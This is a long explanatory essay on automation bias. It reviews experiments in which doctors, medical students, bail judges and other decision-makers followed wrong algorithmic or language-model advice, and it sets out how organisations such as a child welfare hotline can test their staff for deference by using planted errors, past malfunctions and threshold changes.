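Switching the label would not show whether fluency matters, because the wording stays the same. To learn whether a language model's polished prose misleads more than a colleague's hurried note, researchers would have to present the same error in both styles under the same name. Even if Zwaan and her colleagues are right about what caused the drop in scores, a hospital has reason to worry about it, because a widely used model can repeat one mistake to thousands of doctors, far more than would ask a mistaken colleague.

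### A warning and a traffic light

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, June 2026) reports an attempt to reduce the problem. In a similar design, 72 AI-trained doctors were given six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. This time every doctor had access to the flawed advice, and half also saw a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

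ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a copy of the registration, explains how the light worked. Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rated its confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

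Doctors with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. They probably followed fewer flawed recommendations, since the signals gave them a reason to doubt those, but the published figure averages sound and flawed cases together. A similar average could come from a gain of 15 points on the flawed cases and none on the sound ones, or from a gain of 20 on the flawed cases and a loss of 5 on the sound ones, if an orange light made doctors doubt good advice. Separate results for the two kinds of case would show whether the signals reduced the use of correct advice, which the average does not.

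A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean that the doctors relied more on their own judgment. A doctor who rejects every recommendation with a red light and accepts all the others is deferring to the light instead of ChatGPT, and she will score well as long as the light is right. Researchers could test for this by planting errors in the signal too, for example by showing a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

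The light may also have worked better in the trial than it would in a hospital, because planted errors can be easier to spot than genuine ones. GPT-5.1 both gave the advice and served as one of its three judges. If the other two judges share one of GPT-5.1's misconceptions, the doctor will see a reassuring colour beside a wrong answer.

A simpler intervention had already failed in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*. Doctors in that experiment read patients' histories beside an AI system's lists of possible diagnoses. Those who went through a step meant to calibrate their trust were no more accurate than the others, and overestimated the system's accuracy by about 30%. Nothing warned them when they were trusting it too much. The coloured light did give doctors information about the case in front of them, which may be why it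 helped.

### Students who had little to fall back on

Wrong advice should most influence people who know least about the subject. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 111 medical students who had not yet started their main clinical rotations. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. A third of the students had no help, a third read correct AI explanations, and a third read misleading ones, in which true premises often led to a false conclusion.

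The first two columns of figures below come from Solan's news report *Study* (2026). The last column is the share of wrong answers multiplied by the share of errors that matched the planted option.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Errors that landed on the planted option | All answers that landed on the planted option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 25% | 20% |
| Correct | 23% | 30% | 23% |
| Misleading | 9% | 70% | 64% |

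The misleading explanations lowered accuracy by only 12 points but made students 44 points more likely to choose the planted option. Most of the answers that changed would have been wrong anyway. The drop in accuracy therefore understates how much bad advice influences people who would do badly without it, and measuring that influence requires recording which wrong answer each person chose.

With correct explanations, students scored 23%, about what guessing would earn on questions with four or five options. If they had followed these explanations as often as they followed the misleading ones, more than 60% of their answers would have been right. Teng and colleagues conclude that for novices the harm of falsehoods outweighs the benefit of correct guidance. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), an editorial by Ong, Sui and colleagues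 in the same journal, points to the artificial test setting and the lack of supervision, and warns that ready-made answers can leave learners with shallow knowledge. But students with shallow knowledge could still have copied the correct answers. A likelier reason for the low score is that the correct explanations pointed less plainly to one option than the misleading ones did. If so, the experiment is good evidence that misleading text can steer students, but it gives little reason to think that correct text cannot.

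Students could not have relied on their own doubts to catch the errors. Those who read misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. On a three-point scale, students' average confidence was 1.42 without explanations and about 1.9 with either kind of explanation.

A chatbot's ordinary output, with no planted errors, had better effects on a larger class. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, asked 185 second-year students to rank possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. Sixty-five students improved and 26 got worse, and those with the weakest initial answers gained the most. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy had not changed. They could tell that it had changed their minds, but their ratings gave little indication of whether their answers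 had improved.

### Sixty patients with a meaningless label

Doctors can also catch a bad tool by seeing what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave 223 physicians that opportunity in two online experiments. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

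The patients' labels had no effect on their recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
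| Working drug (105 physicians) | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Working drug | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug (118 physicians) | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The two types of patient differed only in their labels, so the labels must have caused the gaps. With the working drug, the average physician left about ten more patients untreated in the "less sensitive" group than in the other, which would mean about five fewer recoveries.

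People who follow a label also see less of the evidence against it. In the experiment with the useless drug, the average physician treated 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients. She saw many people recover after taking the drug and had only six or seven untreated patients to compare them with. Physicians who gave the drug more often tended to rate it as more effective.

Each physician had weaker evidence than the size of the experiment suggests. With the working drug, she would typically treat about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. If recoveries varied at random, chance alone would often make the two recovery rates differ by 14 percentage points or more, so she could not have ruled out a modest real difference between the groups. But chance is a poor explanation for the ratings in the second experiment, because it would rarely make a useless drug look as effective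 as the physicians rated it.

Vinas and colleagues concede that following the labels may have been sensible. The physicians had never encountered the disease, had no patient histories, and probably assumed that someone had validated the AI. Doctors also learn to treat established classification systems as authoritative unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons justify the decisions to treat better than they justify the ratings, in which physicians judged what the drug had done for patients they had just observed.

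The physicians' stated trust in the AI was a poor guide to their behaviour. In the first experiment, those who rated it as more reliable did not follow its labels measurably more. The average rating was 3.65 out of 5, even after the labels had failed to predict who would recover.

### Altered reoffending scores

Before language models were widely used, researchers had shown that a number alone can shift people's estimates towards it. They tested this with COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for many American courts. In a first experiment, 225 people recruited online read short profiles of 40 real defendants from Florida and predicted which would commit another crime within two years. Those who saw the COMPAS scores were right 51.0% of the time and those who did not were right 54.2% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. A written warning that the scores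 might be racially biased made no significant difference either. COMPAS alone was right 65% of the time, so participants seemed to have made little use of it.

The researchers then showed new participants the same 40 defendants with scores lowered or raised by up to three points on a ten-point scale. The participants' own risk estimates averaged 3.88 with the lowered scores and 5.96 with the raised ones. On average, the estimates moved by 57% of the difference between the lowered and raised scores, where 0% would mean ignoring the score and 100% would mean copying it. The researchers had not detected this influence in the first experiment because they checked only whether predictions became more accurate.

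A figure of 57% does not by itself show deference, since COMPAS was more accurate than the participants. It is also an average across participants who used the scores differently. In their comments, some said they ignored the scores, some said they relied on them heavily, and others said they used them as a starting point or to check their own view.

Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, studied the errors that risk tools make on their own. They paid online participants to predict whether defendants would miss their trial or be arrested before it, and whether loan applicants would default. Seeing the tool's prediction made participants more accurate in almost every condition. But across both tasks and six ways of presenting the prediction, participants' reliance on the tool varied with its actual performance in only one case.

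By that measure, participants barely tracked the tool's errors, although a short profile may contain no sign that a prediction will turn out wrong. Green and Chen also found a racial disparity that this lack of information does not excuse. When the tool's prediction was higher than the one participants would have made without it, it influenced their predictions about Black defendants 25.9% more strongly than those about white defendants.

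## Testing for deference in a working organisation

The manager of a child welfare hotline cannot learn from experiments on doctors or online volunteers whether her screeners defer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight set artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI at work. But an organisation can test itself, and it is easiest to start with its own records, which may already contain wrong advice that nobody planted. In this section, advice is wrong if the tool did not work as designed or if the organisation deliberately altered its output.

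### Recalculating past scores

The organisation recalculates every stored score and compares each result with the score the worker saw. Where the two differ, the worker made a real decision after seeing wrong advice. The recalculation needs independently written code, because rerunning a faulty program may reproduce the fault. It also needs a copy of the inputs as they stood when the worker decided, which Allegheny County did not keep.

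Such faults can last for years. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four of them at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where software reminds doctors about overdue tests. One reminder concerned amiodarone, a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid. It was meant to appear when a patient had taken the drug for a year without a recent thyroid test. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the reminder. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so the number of reminders fell too gradually for anyone to notice. Wright discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, while demonstrating the system.

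The researchers then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active reminders had appeared, and found that the one for testing two-year-olds for lead had failed for 850 days. Someone had added conditions about the patient's sex and smoking status, apparently by accident, and left both blank, so no child could meet them. The researchers estimated from the number of reminders on normal days that 176,708 lead reminders and 9,774 amiodarone reminders had failed to appear, though a single patient could account for several.

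Doctors complained quickly when a fault produced too many alerts, as when an upgrade led the software to suggest a mammogram for a two-month-old boy. They were less likely to report missing alerts. But Wright and colleagues also found that users often knew about malfunctions that the hospital's safety leaders and developers mostly did not know about. An organisation should therefore ask staff whether they noticed a fault before concluding that they overlooked it. The hospital was not unusual in having malfunctions. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered a survey, 27 had experienced at least one, although the sample was not representative. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases from several healthcare organisations, including false and missing alerts.

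The Boston study counted missing reminders, not missing tests, so it doesn't show whether doctors depended on the software, but the hospital's records could. Patients who started amiodarone in October 2009 still triggered the reminder a year later, while those who started in December did not. If doctors tested the December group less often, they had been relying on the reminder rather than keeping track themselves. Reminders to test one-year-olds and three-year-olds for lead kept working throughout, so testing at those ages would show whether doctors' habits were changing anyway. A fall in testing would be an omission error, but doctors could just as easily have forgotten the test as taken the missing reminder to mean that the child didn't need one.

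### Planting errors in closed cases

An organisation can't choose which cases past faults affected, and it may not have had any faults. Its next option is to plant errors in closed cases, where the new answers won't affect anyone. The hotline manager could take old referrals, remove the names, alter some of the scores and ask screeners to decide each one as if it had just come in. Referrals from before the tool's launch are especially useful, because comparable staff have already decided them without a score. Hunter and colleagues called such exercises "reliance drills" in the title of a 2024 paper that *Position* (2025) cites.

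*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a protocol for checking AI's judgment in science that the manager could adapt. She would establish the right answer independently, keep a verified copy, introduce one known error, and compare people given neutral instructions with people told to audit the material. If screeners with neutral instructions follow a wrong score, but those told to check it against the file catch the error, then screeners can recognise such errors but do not normally look for them. If neither group catches the error, it was too well hidden for the test to reveal much about deference.

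The manager has to settle several other features of the test before she starts.

| Feature | In a hotline test | The problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided baseline | Some screeners decide the same referrals without a score | Screeners who close a case with a low score might have closed it anyway |
| Errors in both directions | Some scores are too low and others too high | A screener who investigates everyone would seem to resist low scores |
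| Clear and hidden errors | Some screens list no earlier reports when the file has two; others are wrong only in the arithmetic | With hidden errors alone, the test mainly shows who redoes the tool's work |
| Varied evidence | The same wrong score appears with a vague call and with an alarming one | A screener who weighs the evidence well may follow a wrong score when the call is vague |
| Realistic error rate | Wrong scores are about as rare as in ordinary work | Screeners who meet many errors may stop trusting the tool |

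Varying how serious the calls are is the best way to distinguish screeners who weigh the algorithm's advice from those who defer to it, because screeners who defer will not respond to a call's seriousness. Experienced staff can rate how serious each call is beforehand.

The baseline matters most when the tool fails on hard cases. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two leading answers made them much more accurate than the unaided baseline on the 46 questions the model had got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on the 76 it had got wrong. The paper interprets this as over-reliance, but the result would be the same if the model's wrong answers simply didn't help people. Deference should push accuracy below the baseline, at least on questions that people could have answered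 correctly alone.

The test should also give staff the same authority they have at work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out that people need to know which decisions are theirs to make. If a screener normally needs a supervisor's permission to reject a flag, a test that lets her reject it with one click will understate how often she follows flags at work.

### How many cases the test needs

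Small tests produce misleading percentages. The 57% investigation rate for mistaken flags in Allegheny County came from only 41 referrals, so its margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 41) ≈ 0.15,

or 15 percentage points either way, which is more than the nine-point difference from the rate for correct flags, 66%.

A manager who wants to detect a difference of that size can calculate the number of cases in advance. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance (the test's "power") of finding one that does. With equal groups, each needs

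*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

cases, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. For 66% and 57%, this gives 7.84 × 0.4695 / 0.0081, or about 450 cases with right advice and 450 with wrong advice. A larger difference takes far fewer. To tell 90% from 60%, about 30 cases in each group are enough.

Correct scores are plentiful, so the manager can use more of them to reduce the number of wrong scores she needs, but she still needs about 240 wrong scores to detect the nine-point difference. If only one score in 50 is wrong, her screeners must decide about 12,000 referrals to encounter that many errors. The test is therefore slow at a realistic error rate, and speeding it up requires showing staff more errors than they would normally see.

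The formula also holds only if decisions are independent, but one screener's decisions tend to resemble each other. If each screener decides *m* cases and the correlation between her decisions is ρ, comparing one set of screeners with another requires 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many cases. With 20 cases each and a correlation of 0.05, the number needed nearly doubles, to almost 900 per group. Giving every screener both right and wrong scores avoids most of this increase, because her decisions with wrong scores can be compared with her own decisions with right ones.

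### Inserting test cases into live work

A screener may be more careful with old files in a training room than at the end of a long shift. The organisation can check this by mixing test cases into her ordinary queue, as long as something stops her decisions on them from taking effect.

Airports already do something similar with baggage screeners. *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (Route Fifty, 2000) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced threat image projection, which adds fictional guns and other weapons to X-ray images of baggage to keep security staff alert. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software usually inserts fakes into the images of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns at once whether it was a fake. If it was, she examines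 the image again without it, so the bag's real contents still get a proper check. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reports that if she misses a fake, the software displays a message to let her know.

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these events, which 728 screeners encountered at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint. A screener whose record on fakes was one standard deviation better had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower share than they found of the fakes. Results on planted cases can therefore show which people are better at the job but overstate how well they do it.

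Threat image projection tests whether screeners notice a weapon, not whether they defer, because the fake weapon comes with no advice. The airport's machines had no automatic explosive detection for screeners to follow. To test deference, an airport would need software that marks suspicious objects. It could then insert the same fake weapon with a correct mark, with no mark, and with the marking software switched off, and could also add false marks to harmless bags. The false marks would also provide data on false alarms. The airport's data recorded hits and misses but no usable false alarms, so a screener could have earned a good score by pressing the button often.

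The airport data also show that individuals are hard to grade. Buser and colleagues found that each screener had to see about 100 fakes before 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected differences in skill rather than chance. They recommend at least 80% if the results have consequences for the screener, and reaching 80% took an average of 214 fakes. An airport screener saw about 345 fakes in half a year. A hotline screener who handles 1,000 referrals a year, with planted errors in 2% of them, would need five years to see 100. A hotline could therefore use its results to judge the team as a whole, but not to discipline a particular screener.

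*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) offers a closer model for hospitals and agencies. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists who had agreed to take part. They gave the patients fictitious names and records and kept the readings out of official reports. A radiologist learned that a case was a test only if she tried to file a final abnormal report, and none reported recognising one beforehand. The study did not include wrong advice, but a hospital could add it by attaching an incorrect AI result to some of the planted mammograms.

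A hotline could turn closed cases into fictitious written referrals and attach a wrong score to some of them. It should never attach a wrong score to a real child's referral. The software would have to intercept every action the screener takes, not only her final decision, because she might phone a school or ask the police for information. Even a perfect safeguard would leave some risk, because real families would wait while she worked on the fictitious referrals.

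### How a test can change what it measures

Staff who know that tests take place may check more carefully. Airports want this effect, but it means that their results describe screeners who expect tests. If a hotline tests for only one month, it may measure how staff work when they are being unusually careful. If it tests at a low rate all year, the extra care becomes part of the ordinary job, and the results describe how staff normally work. Constant testing also carries a risk, because a screener who has raised an alarm may wrongly assume the bag is safe once the system tells her that it contains no fake, as Buser and colleagues warn.

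The frequency of errors matters too. In the study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, where about 1% of patients had one. Six of those radiologists later read the mammograms in a laboratory, where half of the patients had cancer, and missed 12%. They wrongly recalled 20% of healthy women in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance. When cancer is rare, people seem to need more evidence before they report it. If they also need more evidence before they reject advice that is rarely wrong, experiments in which a quarter or half of the advice is wrong will understate how often people follow wrong advice when it is rare.

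The laboratory itself may also have changed how the radiologists read. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine radiologists reread mammograms they had earlier read in the clinic, and found that they had done better in the clinic. The two studies may differ because Gur's team measured overall performance, whereas the clearest result in Evans's study concerns missed cancers, which increase whenever readers become more reluctant to report anything. Evans's readers may also have been worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue in the clinic, because their error rates, treating cancer as the signal, give a *d′* of about 1.4 there and 1.8 in the laboratory. With only 50 cancers, this gap could be chance. A hospital can't assume that laboratory results will overstate or understate performance in the clinic, and would do better to run some of the same cases in both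 settings.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model how the design of an experiment could alter a judge's willingness to follow a tool. Let *J* be the probability that she adopts its recommendation when she would have decided otherwise. In one version of their model, she takes the tool more seriously the more often she sees it:

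*J* = *b* + *a* × (share of her earlier cases that came with a recommendation).

Suppose *b* is 0.3, *a* is 0.4, and judges who always followed the tool would detain 30 percentage points more defendants. If each judge sees the tool's advice in half of her cases, *J* settles at 0.5 and the tool raises detention by 15 points in those cases. If half of the judges see the advice in every case and the others never do, *J* is 0.7 for the first group and their detention rate rises by 21 points. An experiment that switches the tool on and off from case to case would therefore underestimate its effect in daily use. Assigning each worker to one condition avoids this, but the problem of correlated decisions returns, so the test needs more people.

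In another version, *J* falls as the judge learns of more mistakes. If she follows the tool 80% of the time when she knows of no errors, and *J* drops by one percentage point for each point of known error, she will follow it 75% of the time at an error rate of 5% and only 30% of the time at an error rate of 50%. The same judge would look deferential in the first test and independent in the second. This applies only if she discovers the errors during the test, so an organisation can reduce the effect by withholding feedback until the end, although she will still notice clear errors on her own.

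Raji and Liu also describe a limited-capacity effect, in which judges respond less to the tool as it labels more people high-risk. Their study does not directly support any of these effects. They simulated judges using data from an experiment with one real judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. The researchers who ran that experiment found no significant evidence that one case affected the next. Raji and Liu reply that the statistical test only rearranged the order of cases, so it could not detect an effect of how often the judge saw the tool overall.

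Raees and Papangelis note that people's reliance on a system may also shift over longer use, but most reliance studies measure one-off interactions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson in which Kentucky judges changed their decisions in response to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. The results of a single test soon after a tool's launch could therefore be out of date within a year or two.

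### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

An organisation can also measure a tool's influence without giving erroneous advice, by changing the recommendation while leaving the underlying score alone. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied such a change using about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013. An official phoned a judge, described the case and usually gave a computed risk level: low for 0 to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 or more. From June 2011, a new law recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but the way risk was calculated stayed the same.

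Albright compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it. Before the law, judges were 6.5 percentage points more likely to grant release without money to defendants just below, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high". After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is an estimate of the recommendation's effect. It amounts to a rise of almost 40% over the 16% of defendants scoring 14 who were granted such release.

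The law also made it compulsory to mention the risk level, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. To allow for this, Albright measured the label's effect at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The effect was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80% of cases. With that correction, the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or roughly 30% to 40%, in cases near the cut-off.

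Judges mostly knew the risk level already, so they learned little about the defendant from the recommendation. Albright argues that it influenced them by reducing their exposure to blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can blame the legislature. Further evidence comes from people arrested for minor offences with no risk factors. Their low risk was obvious without a tool, yet the share of lenient decisions in their cases rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

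The data fit this explanation but do not establish it, because nobody observed the judges' motives. Judges may have accepted that the legislature had the authority to set a more lenient policy, which Raz would consider a good reason to follow it. They also had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Either could have raised the release rate even if judges did not fear blame.

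Albright's design measures how strongly a recommendation influences real decisions when the evidence about the case hardly changes. Planted errors measure this poorly because a wrong score changes the apparent evidence as well as the advice, and people in an experiment have little to fear from a mistake. The Maryland comparison of mistaken and correct months also measured the influence of a recommendation. But Albright's design cannot show whether judges would notice bad advice, because the recommendation was a policy choice, not a correct or incorrect answer. A judge who weighed it carefully could have changed their decisions as much as one who stopped thinking about the case. Planted errors can distinguish between these two kinds of judge if the strength of the evidence varies.

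An organisation can use Albright's method whenever it moves a threshold. Allegheny County, for example, made screening out the default for some families with scores below 11. Among families whose children were all at least 12 years old, researchers could compare those scoring 10 with those scoring 11, before and after the change. If screeners began closing many more cases at 10 but not at 11, the default would be the likely reason.
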